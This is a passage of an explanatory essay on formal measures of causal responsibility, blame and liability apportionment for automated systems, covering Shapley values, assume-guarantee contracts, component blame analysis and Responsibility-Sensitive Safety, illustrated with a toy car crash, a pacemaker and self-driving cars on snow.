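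Yaacov and colleagues describe the older measure as the special case in which d is the number of variables changed. This is slightly wrong, because that definition would give the toy car's driver 1/2 and each machine fault 1/3, whereas the older measure gives the driver 1 and each fault 1/2. Their search is unaffected because it uses only the order of the values, which is the same in both cases.

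They tested the new measure in two driving simulators, with 100 crashes for each type of track and between 10 and 14 obstacles. A search guided by distance consistently needed fewer simulations than one guided by the older measure. Because a crash can have several possible explanations, they also scored how early each ranking covered all of them. The distance-weighted ranking scored higher in 74 of 75 combinations of track and number of obstacles and tied in the other. On one winding track with 12 obstacles, the score rose from 0.10 to 0.45.

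These are good results for debugging, but they don't transfer easily to judging people or companies. The variables are obstacles, so an explanation identifies the scenes in which the controller fails, not the developer or tester who should have dealt with them. Scores based on distance can also rank faults in the wrong order for judging responsibility. Suppose the toy car's braking works and only the detector is at fault, with distance measured in seconds of delay. A detector that is 0.1 seconds too late scores 0.91 and one that is 2 seconds too late scores 0.33, because the smaller delay would have been easier to correct. An engineer looking for the easiest repair might want that ranking, but a court would not want to treat the worse detector as less responsible.

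### Moral responsibility for AI systems

Chockler and Halpern say that their definitions leave out intentions and alternative actions, which moral judgements need. Beckers (2023), in *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, adds the alternatives. In his definition, an agent is responsible for an outcome if its action caused the outcome and it believed that it could have done better in one of two ways:

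- Another action would have made the outcome less likely.
- Another action would have left the outcome equally likely but made the agent less likely to be its cause.

The second way prevents agents from using redundant faults as an excuse. Suppose one supplier sells the toy car's late detector, knowing that the braking is disabled, and another disables the braking, knowing that the detector is late. Each can truthfully say that its fault did not change the probability of a crash. If only the first way counted, neither would be responsible. Beckers finds this unacceptable. Under his definition, both are responsible because each could have avoided being a cause without making a crash more likely.

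He ranks the two because an agent that cares only about not being the cause can do great harm. In one of his examples, a man thinks there is a 60% chance that someone else will set off a bomb. Flipping a switch would make the explosion certain but, because of how the detonators are wired, would lower the probability that his own choice causes it from 60% to 40%. A machine programmed only to avoid causing harm would therefore flip the switch.

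Beckers also defines a degree of responsibility, which adds the increase in the outcome's probability to a weighted increase in the probability of causing it. With the beliefs in the table above, the toy car's driver gets 0.1 + 0.1α and the company gets 0.5 + 0.5α, where Beckers does not specify the weight α. The company has the higher degree of responsibility for any positive weight, as it did with degree of blame.

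For the causal condition, Beckers uses his own version of the NESS test, because the Halpern-Pearl definition gives the wrong answer in some cases that matter for responsibility. In one case, a gang leader orders his followers to join him in shooting a victim. They obey, and any one bullet would have been enough to kill. If the leader hadn't acted, nobody would have, so he is a cause by himself. The modified Halpern-Pearl definition then excludes the followers, since no change to their actions could save the victim while the leader still shoots. The philosophers who devised the example called this "a morally intolerable result". It would also be a problem for AI agents that take orders from other agents, because an agent that carried out a harmful order alongside its supervisor would not count as a cause.

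Beckers assumes that an AI system controls whatever it does when its program runs correctly. This is a much weaker condition than the voluntary choice that Porter and colleagues require, so "moral responsibility" means different things in the two approaches. His definition also requires the agent to have beliefs about the effects of alternative actions. A planner that compares routes by their probability of a collision has something like these beliefs. The toy car's detector only labels what is in front of it, so the definition barely applies to it.

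### Does the answer depend on the choice of variables?

The analyst's choice of variables can change the result even if every version of the model predicts the same crashes. Halpern's forest-fire example can be adapted to the toy car to show this. Suppose the analyst adds a variable for "the detector gave a timely warning and the disabled braking did not respond to it". The car now crashes if the driver isn't looking and either the detector is late or the new variable is true. This happens in the same combinations of faults as before. In the actual crash, the detector was late, so the new variable was false. If the analyst holds it false and makes the detector's warning timely, the car doesn't crash. The late detector is now a cause by itself with a degree of 1, and the disabled braking falls from 1/2 to 0, which favors the company that disabled it.

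*Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* accepts that there may be no single right model and calls this a feature. It argues that people who disagree about causes often disagree about which model describes the world better, and that making this disagreement explicit is useful. This is a good reply when the extra variable describes something that investigators can check. If the braking acts only on the detector's signal, then the late signal did take effect first, as Suzy's rock did, and the car's logs could show it. If the braking has its own radar, there was no such sequence and the extra variable misdescribes the car.

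The reply is weaker when both models are accurate and differ only in detail. If two companies were equally careless, a court may not care which fault took effect first. The degree of blame is more stable here. The company thought the detector was sound, so it expected that, with braking disabled, the car would not respond to a timely warning whenever the driver looked away. Its blame is therefore 0.5 in either model. But Chockler and Halpern's measure also depends on which hypothetical changes the analyst allows. In the bottle example, Suzy's degree of responsibility is 1 if the analyst may suppose that Billy's accurate throw somehow misses, and 1/2 if the analyst rules that out as unreasonable. An investigator who reports a degree should therefore also report the model and the hypothetical changes allowed.

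### Does causation ignore norms?

The equation for the toy car is the same whether or not the driver was supposed to be looking. If the car were a driverless taxi and D meant that the passenger was reading a book, the passenger's degree of responsibility would still be 1. Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, regarded a problem of this kind as a serious defect in the original definition and concluded that causation must involve more than the equations.

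His remedy, which he later refined with the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock, is to rank possible situations by how normal they are and, when asking what would have happened otherwise, to consider only those at least as normal as the actual one. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* illustrates this with a patient whose doctor forgets to treat him in a hospital with 100 doctors. Any of the other 99 could have treated him, so without the ranking all 100 omissions are causes of his continued illness. With the ranking, only the assigned doctor's omission is a cause, because it is normal for a doctor to treat a patient assigned to her and abnormal for an unassigned doctor to step in. Similarly, the taxi passenger's failure to watch the road is not a cause if it is abnormal for passengers to watch it, while the two machine faults remain a cause because working machinery is normal.

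"Normal" can mean either what usually happens or what ought to happen, and these differ for people who supervise machines. A safety driver has a duty to watch the road, but the automation research that Elish cites suggests that attention tends to lapse. The driver's inattention may not count as a cause if "normal" means what usually happens, but it does if "normal" means what ought to happen. The analyst has to choose a meaning, and someone who reads only the final number can't tell which one the analyst chose.

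Building duties into causation also brings back the confusion between cause and liability that Wright and Puppe criticized. Under Porter and colleagues' approach, the taxi passenger's reading can count as a cause without making the passenger liable or blameworthy, because the passenger had no duty to watch the road.

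## Dividing responsibility into shares

The toy car's degrees of responsibility, 1 for the driver and 1/2 for each machine fault, add up to 2 because an analyst works out each one separately. A court or an insurer dividing $100,000 in crash damages needs shares that add up to 1, because otherwise the payments would total $200,000.

*Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value* (Ferey and Dehez, 2016) describes two legal rules that depend on such shares. Under several liability, each wrongdoer owes the victim only its own share. Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect the full amount from any wrongdoer, and whoever pays can then recover the others' shares from them.

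The simplest method is to divide each degree of responsibility by the total, which gives the driver 1/2 and each machine fault 1/4. These shares add up to one, but Chockler and Halpern's definition gives no reason to split money in proportion to degrees. The Shapley value gives different numbers and is derived from stated principles.

### The Shapley value

The economist Lloyd Shapley published his rule in 1953. According to *From Verification to Causality-based Explications* (2021), its original purpose was to divide fairly a surplus that several producers had earned together. To divide a harm instead, let the players be faults or parties, and let v(S) be the harm that a set S of them would have produced without the others. The marginal contribution of player i to S is the extra harm when i joins, v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S). The Shapley value averages this over every order in which the players could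 join:

φᵢ(v) = Σ [s! (n − s − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum is over every set S of players that leaves out i, where s is the number of players in S and n is the total number of players. The fraction is the proportion of orderings of the n players in which exactly the members of S come before i.

Shapley proved that this is the only rule that satisfies four axioms (N is the set of all players, and an empty set does no harm):

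| Axiom | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | The shares add up to the whole harm | Σ φᵢ(v) = v(N) |
| Symmetry | Players who contribute equally get equal shares | If v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S ∪ {j}) for every S without i or j, then φᵢ(v) = φⱼ(v) |
| Null player | A player who never adds any harm gets nothing | If v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S) for every S, then φᵢ(v) = 0 |
| Additivity | A player's share of two harms together is the sum of its shares of each | φᵢ(v + w) = φᵢ(v) + φᵢ(w) |

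In 1985, Peyton Young showed that a single axiom, monotonicity, can replace the last two. Monotonicity requires that a player's share never falls when its marginal contributions stay the same or rise. Ferey and Dehez find this set of axioms better suited to law.

For the toy car, v(S) is 1 if S contains the driver's inattention and at least one machine fault, and 0 otherwise. There are six orders in which the faults can join:

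| Order of joining | Fault that completes the crash |
|---|---|
| Driver, detector, braking | Detector |
| Driver, braking, detector | Braking |
| Detector, driver, braking | Driver |
| Braking, driver, detector | Driver |
| Detector, braking, driver | Driver |
| Braking, detector, driver | Driver |

The driver completes the crash in four of the six orders and each machine fault in one, so the shares are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. The orders are used only for averaging and do not represent which fault happened first.

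Unlike degrees of responsibility, the Shapley value also depends on how many ways a player can make a difference. Baier, Funke and Majumdar (2021), in *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation*, give an example with three guards. A prisoner dies if the first guard loads a gun and the second fires it, or if the third fires a gun that is already loaded. The prisoner survives only if the third guard holds fire and either the first leaves the other gun unloaded or the second doesn't fire it. Each guard belongs to a pair that could guarantee the prisoner's survival, so a measure like Chockler and Halpern's gives all of them 1/2. The third guard belongs to both pairs, so the Shapley value gives him 2/3 and the others 1/6 each.

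### Components or companies

Suppose one company made the toy car's detector and also disabled its braking. If an analyst treats the company as a single player, the crash requires both the driver and the company. Each is added last in one of the two possible orders, so each party's share becomes 1/2. Each party's degree of responsibility becomes 1, because a change by either would have prevented the crash.

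The company's share has risen from 1/3 (the combined shares of its two faults) to 1/2, although nothing about the crash has changed. The gap widens with more faults. If the car had ten machine faults, any of which was enough to cause a crash when the driver wasn't looking, an analyst who counted them separately would give the driver 10/11 and the company only 1/11. The company would therefore get a smaller share of the responsibility for having built a worse car.

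Counting components separately doesn't always reduce the company's share. If the crash had required the driver's inattention and both machine faults, each of the three would get 1/3. The company's share would then be 2/3 if counted as two components, but 1/2 if counted as one party.

For compensation, the players should therefore be the parties who will pay, with everything a party controls counted together. Otherwise a company could change its bill by redrawing a system diagram or moving its braking team into a subsidiary. An engineer who wants to know what to repair needs shares for components, and can get them by dividing in two stages, with half going to the company and then half of that to each fault. Separate suppliers who had no control over each other are harder to deal with, because each pays for the other's fault if they are treated as one party and benefits from it if they are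 treated separately.

### Two cars on snow

The toy car example leaves out chance, but real braking works only some of the time. In *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, Mu and Najib apply the Shapley value to two self-driving cars approaching a junction on a snowy road. If they brake, car 1 has a 0.2 chance of failing to stop and car 2 has a 0.6 chance. They collide only if neither stops. In the example, neither car brakes, and they collide.

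To find what a car contributed, Mu and Najib hold its choice fixed and assume that any car outside the set does its best to prevent the collision:

| Cars whose choice not to brake is held fixed | Probability of a collision |
|---|---|
| Both | 1 |
| Car 1 only (car 2 brakes) | 0.6 |
| Car 2 only (car 1 brakes) | 0.2 |
| Neither (both brake) | 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 |

Averaging each car's marginal contributions over the two orders gives:

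- Car 1: ½(0.6 − 0.12) + ½(1 − 0.2) = 0.64
- Car 2: ½(0.2 − 0.12) + ½(1 − 0.6) = 0.24

The shares add up to 0.88. The remaining 0.12 is the chance that the cars would have collided even if both had braked, and Mu and Najib assign it to neither car.

Car 1 gets the larger share because it was better able to stop. Braking by car 1 would have reduced the chance of a collision from 1 to 0.2, while braking by car 2 would have reduced it only to 0.6. This is reasonable as a measure of how much each decision mattered, since someone who could easily have prevented a harm made more difference by not acting than someone who would probably have failed.

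It is less reasonable as a way to divide a bill, because it matters why car 2 brakes poorly. Suppose its owner never replaced its worn tyres, and good ones would have made it as capable as car 1. With good tyres on both cars, each would have a share of 0.48, and 0.04 would be left to chance. The owner's neglect has halved car 2's share, raised car 1's and tripled the share left to chance. An analyst can correct this by including buying good tyres among the things car 2's owner could have done. The baseline is then a world in which both cars have good tyres and brake, and both shares are 0.48 again. So the 0.12 is chance only if nobody should have done anything about the tyres, the speed of the cars or the snow on the road.

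The numbers are also shares of a probability, which is 1 in this example. If car 1 had braked and slid into the junction while car 2 drove through without braking, the chance of a collision would have been 0.2. By the same method, car 1 would have a share of 0 and car 2 a share of 0.08, with 0.12 left to chance. An insurer would have to divide these numbers by 0.2 to turn them into shares of an actual loss. Car 2 would then bear 40% of the loss, although it was the only car that did anything wrong.

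Mu and Najib prove that their shares satisfy efficiency (with 0.88 as the total to be divided), symmetry and the null-player axiom. They also state that a car's share for either of two outcomes occurring is the sum of its shares for each, provided the outcomes cannot both happen and the car had some chance of avoiding both, but this fails in a simple case. Suppose a sliding car can steer left into a fence, steer right into a wall, or brake, which gives it a 50% chance of stopping safely and a 25% chance of hitting each. It steers left. Its responsibility for hitting the fence is 1, since steering right would certainly have avoided the fence, and its responsibility for hitting the wall is 0. But its responsibility for hitting either one is only 0.5, because braking, its best option, still left a 50% chance of a collision. An insurer would therefore reach a total of 1 by assessing the two kinds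 of damage separately, but 0.5 by assessing them together.

### What the parties could have done together

Baier and colleagues apply the Shapley value to three kinds of responsibility:

- A group has forward responsibility if its members could together guarantee that the harm won't happen, whatever everyone else does.
- It has strategic backward responsibility if, at some point in the actual events, its members still had that power and knew enough to use it.
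- It has causal backward responsibility if the harm would not have happened had the group acted differently while everyone else kept to the same strategies.

In each case, the definition counts only the smallest groups, so adding a bystander doesn't create a new one. A set of players has a value of 1 if it contains one of these groups and 0 otherwise.

The three kinds come apart if the toy car's braking worked and only the driver and the detector were at fault. Suppose also that different companies supplied the detector and the braking:

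| Kind of responsibility | Driver | Detector supplier | Braking supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| Strategic, if no party knew what the others had done | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| Strategic, if the detector supplier knew that the braking worked | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Causal | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

The forward shares are the same whatever later goes wrong, so they could help a safety team decide before release whose duties matter most. They would be a bad basis for compensation, because the braking supplier would pay a sixth of the cost of a crash in which its product worked. The strategic shares have the same defect when the suppliers know nothing about each other, but they can change with what a supplier knows. If the detector supplier knows that the braking works, its share triples, because it could then have prevented the crash by itself.

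The causal shares amount to a but-for test for groups, so they differ from Halpern's results when one cause takes effect before another. Suzy and Billy each get 1/2 for the broken bottle, although only Suzy's rock hit it. Baier and colleagues defend this by replacing the children with two assassins who shoot at the same moment, and say that we would hold both responsible whichever bullet arrived first. Their argument is persuasive about the assassins' guilt but less so about who should pay for the bottle, since Billy didn't break it.

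Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, start from a different problem. A hundred fishermen share a lake whose fish will die out if ten or more of them overfish. Each expects at least ten others to do so, concludes that his own catch will make no difference, and overfishes. Judged one at a time, they have almost no blame, but the group is plainly to blame. Friedenberg and Halpern therefore measure the group's blameworthiness before dividing it:

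group blameworthiness = (fall in the probability of harm) × (M − extra cost) / M

The fall in probability is the one the group could have achieved by coordinating, and the extra cost is the cost of that coordination. The number M sets how far cost counts as an excuse. If several plans were possible, the analyst uses the one that gives the group the highest degree of blameworthiness. The Shapley value then divides that blameworthiness among the members.

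This helps when suppliers use each other's faults as an excuse. Suppose the toy car's detector supplier and the company that disabled its braking each knew about the other's fault and thought there was a 0.5 chance that the driver would not be looking. Correcting either fault alone would not have lowered the chance of a crash, but correcting both would have lowered it by 0.5. If arranging both corrections would have cost a fifth of M, the pair's blameworthiness is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, and each company's share is 0.2. If the companies had no means of communicating, the pair's blameworthiness is close to 0.

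Companies could exploit the cost term by making coordination difficult, for example by refusing to share test results. Friedenberg and Halpern partly account for this by letting the formula use the costs and beliefs that society considers reasonable instead of the parties' own.

### From causal share to share of fault

The causal shares don't depend on how badly anyone behaved. The driver in the toy car example gets a 2/3 share whether he was watching a film or had fainted. Ferey and Dehez add fault as a second step for harms that happen in sequence.

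Suppose a driver hits a pedestrian and causes $60,000 of injuries, and a careless hospital then makes them $40,000 worse. Ferey and Dehez require that each wrongdoer pay at least the damage it would have caused alone and at most the damage that would not have occurred without it. The driver must therefore pay between $60,000 and $100,000, and the hospital between nothing and $40,000. The Shapley value splits the later damage equally, because it would not have occurred without both of them, so the driver pays $80,000 and the hospital $20,000. A judge who thinks the hospital was three times as much at fault can replace the equal split with weights of 1/4 and 3/4, so that the driver pays $70,000 and the hospital $30,000.

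Ferey and Dehez argue that this matches the American Law Institute's advice to courts, which is to divide damages by causation as far as possible and then by responsibility. However, the match is loose because, as they show, every division within the permitted range corresponds to some set of weights. The model can therefore rule out a verdict that makes the hospital pay for the original injuries, but it doesn't determine which of the remaining verdicts is right.

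The causal step limits the division even less in the toy car's case. If one company caused both machine faults, the company and the driver were each necessary for the whole loss, so any division from 0–100 to 100–0 is permitted. The equal shares come only from the symmetry axiom, which applies because the model contains no information about fault. A court that found the company four times as careless as the driver could divide the loss 80–20 without contradicting the causal analysis. Percentages of fault, like the third that a Florida jury assigned to Tesla, are therefore judgements about conduct that a Shapley calculation alone could not have produced.

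If the two machine faults belong to separate companies, the limits on payment give a much worse result. Neither fault added any damage once the other was present, so neither company can be made to pay anything, and the driver must pay for everything. The but-for test makes the same mistake about redundant causes. Ferey and Dehez confine their results to simpler cases. They treat redundant causes separately in *Overdetermined Causation Cases, Contribution and the Shapley Value*, where they also use the Shapley value to assess each wrongdoer's contribution.

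### Does somebody have to bear all of it?

The efficiency axiom makes sense for compensation, because a loss has a definite size and the victim bears whatever nobody else pays. Blame has no fixed total, however. If one of the two assassins had stayed at home, the other would have done the same thing, and it would be strange to say that his responsibility for the murder had doubled. Friedenberg and Halpern mention an older objection by the philosopher David Cooper, who compared collective responsibility to the flavour of a stew, which comes from the combination of ingredients and has no definite portion belonging to each. Friedenberg and Halpern think Cooper would reject efficiency.

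Some of the formal models also leave part of the harm unassigned. In Baier and colleagues' account, every share is 0 if the parties could not have guaranteed a safe outcome even by working together. Mu and Najib attribute 0.12 of the collision to chance.

Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026) take the opposite view in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*. They consider AI agents that carry out long tasks using tools and add-ons from many suppliers, and want developers to record how each action came about. They define a party's causal contribution as the probability of the harm, given what happened, minus the probability if the party's decisions had been neutralised. Each party's share of responsibility is proportional to its contribution, but is 0 if the party could not reasonably have foreseen the harm. The rest is residual institutional responsibility, so the total is always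 1. Institutions such as regulators and certification bodies bear this residual if they could have closed the gap through standards, monitoring or compensation schemes but failed to.

In an example from Hu and colleagues, an agent working on a website types an unsuitable search and later leaves the site for an external search engine. They trace the unsuitable search to the developer of an add-on, who had not specified where it should search, and the agent's leaving the site to the platform operator, who had not restricted where the agent could go. They leave the residual responsibility to institutions but calculate no shares, because people would first have to choose how to weight legal, moral and other considerations.

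The proposal usefully groups everything a party built or maintained under that party's name, which prevents a company from dividing itself into components. But in the toy car example, if separate companies are behind the machine faults, neutralising either one changes nothing, so both have a contribution of 0 and the driver bears all the responsibility. Hu and colleagues include a condition against evasion, but it only covers parties whose contribution is above 0.

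The definition also fails to determine the size of the residual. Suppose one company caused both machine faults but could not have foreseen the crash. The conditions allow the driver to bear the whole loss, which leaves no residual and makes him a liability sink for the company's faults. They also allow him to bear half and leave half to institutions, in which case the public may pay for those faults through a compensation fund.

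The residual also cannot be assigned to anyone when no institution failed. If a road authority should have gritted the snowy junction, it is a natural candidate for the 0.12 that Mu and Najib leave to chance. If it had gritted the road properly and the weather still left the cars with a 0.12 chance of colliding, Hu and colleagues' total of 1 would require an institution to be responsible for that 0.12. Yet under their own test, institutions bear the residual only when they failed to act. A legislature could still have a public fund pay that part of the victim's loss without finding anyone responsible for it.

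## Contracts between components and their suppliers

In a Shapley calculation, a party's share of responsibility depends partly on what the analyst thinks it should have done, such as replacing worn tyres. Engineers who use assume-guarantee contracts write down each party's obligations before anything goes wrong.

### Assumptions, guarantees and breaches

*Computing GR(1) Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2026) defines a contract as a pair (A, G). A is a set of assumptions about the component's inputs, and G is what the component must deliver whenever those assumptions hold. A component satisfies the contract if A implies G, so it complies automatically whenever A is false. After an accident, this leads to one of four conclusions:

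| Assumptions | Guarantee | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Held | Held | No breach |
| Held | Failed | The component is at fault |
| Failed | Failed | Look at whoever had to secure the assumptions |
| Failed | Held | The component did better than it had to, but somebody may still have neglected the assumptions |

Calling a component "at fault" means only that it violated its contract. In Porter and colleagues' scheme, software has tasks but no duties, so the supplier has to answer for the violation.

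An integrator that sells two components as one product needs a contract for the combination. If their separate contracts are (A, G) and (A′, G′), the combined contract is:

- Assumptions: (A and A′) or (A and not G) or (A′ and not G′)
- Guarantee: (G or not A) and (G′ or not A′)

The guarantee is that each component meets its own contract. The odd term is "A and not G", which describes a breach, where a component's assumptions held but it did not meet its guarantee. The formula counts this as a case where the combined assumptions hold. If the detector fails in this way, the integrator therefore can't excuse the product by telling the buyer that the planner never got the input it assumed.

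McGeorge and Glomsrud (2025), in *A modular risk concept for complex systems*, describe why they turned to contracts for an autonomous ferry. They work for DNV, a Norwegian company that certifies ships. They first tried to build a single safety case for the ferry's navigation, but it needed too many elements with too many dependencies, and the companies involved didn't necessarily want to show each other all their details. With contracts, each company can argue for its own part:

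| Part | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Situational awareness | Obstacles have the properties and behaviour relevant to the location | Data on obstacles and on the ferry's own state |
| Motion planning | It receives all these data, a valid route and a safe minimum distance, and the positioning system carries out its commands | The next position that keeps the ferry safe |
| Dynamic positioning | It receives a desired position | It moves the ferry there |
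| Company that deploys the ferry | | It enters a valid route and a safe minimum distance |

McGeorge and Glomsrud check each contract by asking whether the guarantee could fail even if every assumption were true. They check each connection by asking whether one component could keep its guarantee while the assumption that relies on it was false. Suppose the situational awareness software covers only the obstacles expected in that harbour, while the planner assumes that it receives data on every obstacle. A swimmer could then be missing from the data even though both suppliers had kept their contracts, and the mistake would be in the connection between the two components.

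### A detector, a planner and a brake

An invented emergency braking system shows how the rule works along a chain:

| Component | Assumptions | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Detector | The lens is clean and the car is doing at most 50 km/h | It reports a pedestrian within 0.3 seconds of her being 30 metres ahead |
| Planner | The detector's reports are accurate | It commands full braking within 0.2 seconds of a report |
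| Brake | The road is dry and the tyres are sound | It responds within 0.2 seconds and slows the car by at least 6 m/s² |

The integrator has to check that these guarantees are enough. At 50 km/h, or 13.9 m/s, the car covers 9.7 metres during the 0.7 seconds of delay and another 16.1 metres while braking (13.9² ÷ 12). It stops after 25.8 metres, with 4.2 metres to spare.

At 60 km/h, it would need 34.8 metres to stop and would hit her, even if all three components reacted as fast as before. The detector's assumption about speed would have failed, so the investigators would look for whoever had to limit the speed. If the integrator had given nobody that job, the integrator would be at fault.

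The wording of an assumption can also release a supplier from too much responsibility. If the planner's supplier had written "reports arrive on time" into its assumptions, a report a tenth of a second late would have freed the planner from any obligation to brake.

### Which of several breaches caused the failure

An investigator may find two or three breaches in the logs, and some of them may have made no difference. Gregor Gössler and Daniel Le Métayer proposed a method for sorting them in *A General Trace-Based Framework of Logical Causality* (2013). Gössler and Aştefănoaei (2014), in *Blaming in Component-Based Real-Time Systems*, refined it for systems in which timing matters. Their version works as follows:

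1. Cut the suspected component's log at its first breach.
2. Cut from the other logs everything that could not have happened if the suspect had behaved correctly.
3. Continue the shortened logs in every way the contracts allow. Any breach by another component that is still in the logs stays there.
4. If the system failure occurs in none of these continuations, the suspect's breach was a cause.

Applied to the braking system, the method gives these results:

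| Detector late by | Planner late by | Distance needed to stop | Causes of the collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 s | 0.2 s | 31.4 m | Both breaches |
| 0.4 s | 0.1 s | 32.7 m | The detector's breach |
| 0.4 s | 0.4 s | 36.9 m | The detector's breach |

In the top row, the car would have stopped in time if either component had kept its contract. In the middle row, it would not have stopped in time even if the planner had been on time. The result in the bottom row is more doubtful, because the planner's delay alone would have been enough to cause a collision. The method clears the planner because its delay came after the detector's late report. Correcting the detector removes that report and everything that followed from it, and the method then assumes that the planner works properly. That assumption is fair if the late report slowed the planner down, but not if the planner is always slow.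 An investigator could find out by giving the planner an on-time report and timing its response.

The earliest breach isn't always a cause. Gössler and Aştefănoaei tested the method on a model of a pacemaker with seven components. One component didn't send a signal due after 400 milliseconds. Later, another paced the heart's upper chamber only 200 milliseconds after a beat of the lower chamber, instead of waiting 850. The early pacing did not depend on the missing signal, so only the second component's breach was a cause. The software took about 18 seconds to analyse both breaches. In a model of a chemical reactor, it identified two of three breaches as causes.

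They prove that every system failure has a cause, but only for systems that cannot fail while all components meet their specifications. If the integrator is wrong to think the specifications rule out failure, there may be no breach to find. Bredereke, Larsson and colleagues (2006), in *04511 Breakout Group*, add that sometimes nobody can blame any group of components smaller than the whole, and the integrator isn't necessarily at fault either. They suggest that blaming the wrong component may be better than blaming none, because it gets an investigation started. That would be a poor basis for making a supplier pay, though it may be sensible advice for engineers looking for a repair.

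The method treats components as black boxes, so it depends on their specifications and logs. *Program Actions as Actual Causes* (2015) mentions a counterexample in which a version of the method misses some causes because it doesn't fully capture how one component affects another. Gössler and Aştefănoaei themselves note that if a pacemaker had behaved differently, the heart would have too, so a realistic analysis also needs a model of the heart. The 2015 paper separates finding causes from assigning blame, which it says requires further criteria, such as intention and the ability to choose.

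### A contract between road users

Cars on a public road have no integrator who could write contracts for all of them. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) proposed a substitute called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). The three worked at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems. They sought an interpretation of the legal duty to take reasonable care that was exact enough for mathematical proofs. Under the five rules of RSS, drivers must not hit the car in front, cut in recklessly or insist on their right of way, and they must be careful where they can't see well and avoid a crash if they can do so without causing another.

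In *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, Hasuo (2022) interprets these rules as contracts. Each car guarantees that it will follow them and may assume that the others will too. It needs that assumption because a car surrounded by traffic can't stop its neighbours from driving into it.

For the rule about the car in front, RSS has a formula for the minimum safe distance:

d = vᵣρ + ½aρ² + (vᵣ + aρ)² / 2b − v_f² / 2B

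Here vᵣ and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the rear car's response time and a is its greatest acceleration during that time. The rear car then brakes at a rate of at least b, and the front car brakes at a rate of at most B. If the result is negative, the minimum distance is 0.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), the response time is 1 second, a is 2 m/s², b is 4 m/s² and B is 8 m/s². In the worst case, the rear car is still accelerating when the front car brakes:

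- During the response time, the rear car covers 20 + 1 = 21 metres and reaches 22 m/s.
- It then needs 22² ÷ 8 = 60.5 metres to stop.
- The front car stops in 20² ÷ 16 = 25 metres.

The safe distance is 21 + 60.5 − 25 = 56.5 metres. The familiar two-second rule would give 40 metres.

Once the gap is smaller than this, RSS requires the rear car to brake at 4 m/s² or more after its response time, and forbids the front car from braking harder than 8 m/s². The cars can't collide if both comply, so whichever car failed to comply is responsible for any collision. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used KeYmaera X, a program for proving theorems about computer-controlled physical systems, to confirm that the model is safe for cars travelling one behind the other.

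The rear car therefore assumes that the front car will brake at no more than 8 m/s², and the front car has a duty not to brake harder. Suppose a driver brakes at 10 m/s² to avoid a child, and a car 56.5 metres behind, which does only the minimum that RSS requires, runs into her. RSS would make her responsible, although few people would say she had done anything wrong. Raising the limit to 10 m/s² would protect her, but the safe distance would grow to 61.5 metres. With no limit, it would be 81.5 metres, because the rear car would have to treat every car ahead as stationary. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues think regulators should set the values. This seems right, because whoever chooses them also decides which driver is responsible in such cases.

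### Unknown brakes and uncertain sensors

*Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) examines how these proofs apply on real roads. Intel, Mobileye's parent company, paid for the research and employed Weast. Koopman and colleagues found that the formula can fail if the rear car has the better brakes. Swapping the two braking rates in the example gives a safe distance of 1.25 metres, but the gap would shrink by 3 metres during the response time alone, so the cars would collide. The distance needed is 7.5 metres. The original proof is valid because it assumes that the front car brakes harder, but a car that used the formula without checking this assumption could follow much too closely. The paper extends the formula to cover such cases.

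A car also can't know exactly how hard the car in front can brake, or how well its own brakes will work on the next stretch of road. Koopman and colleagues calculated safe distances for two cars at 25 m/s, with a response time of half a second (1 g is about 9.8 m/s²):

| Rear car's braking | Front car's braking | Safe distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6–1.0 g | 0.7–1.0 g | 40.5 m |
| 0.3–0.4 g | 0.7–1.0 g | 100.1 m |
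| 0.05–0.1 g, as on ice | 0.7–1.0 g | 695.3 m |
| 0.05–0.1 g, as on ice | Above 1 g | 727.2 m |

A car that always allowed for the worst case would have to stay 727 metres behind the car in front, even in summer. Koopman and colleagues therefore propose dividing the operational design domain into many smaller ones, such as flat dry motorway or icy hills, and proving safety separately in each. The remaining uncertainty is whether the car has selected the right one. The contracts therefore need a new guarantee that it has, and somebody has to be responsible for the components this depends on, such as the one that recognises ice.

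The formula also assumes that the measured distance is correct. If a sensor overestimates distances by 5%, a measured gap of 56.5 metres is really 53.8. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues deal with sensor errors separately. They argue that test driving cannot show that a car causes less than one death in a billion hours, because this would take about 30 billion miles and would have to start again whenever the planning software changed. Even 30 billion miles would be too few, since a car with exactly that death rate would have a 37% chance of completing a billion hours without a death. RSS is meant to replace such tests for the planner. They say that about 100,000 hours of recorded data are enough to test the sensors if the car has independent systems for detecting each object. Two systems that each fail in one hour out of 100,000 would both fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours.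 However, heavy rain can affect cameras and laser sensors together, and then the calculation no longer holds.

Hasuo describes another partial remedy, in which a simple controller takes over from the main one whenever the car is about to break an RSS rule. Engineers then need proofs only for the simple controller and the switch between the two, not for a learned planner. But the switch still relies on sensor measurements. Hasuo lists research on rules that tolerate measurement errors as one answer to this.

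RSS has influenced standards without becoming compulsory. Hasuo singled out the work on IEEE 2846, a standard published in 2022. It lists the kinds of assumptions a safety model for automated driving should make about other road users, such as how hard they may brake. It doesn't set values for these assumptions or require anyone to use RSS.

### Agreements between carmakers and suppliers

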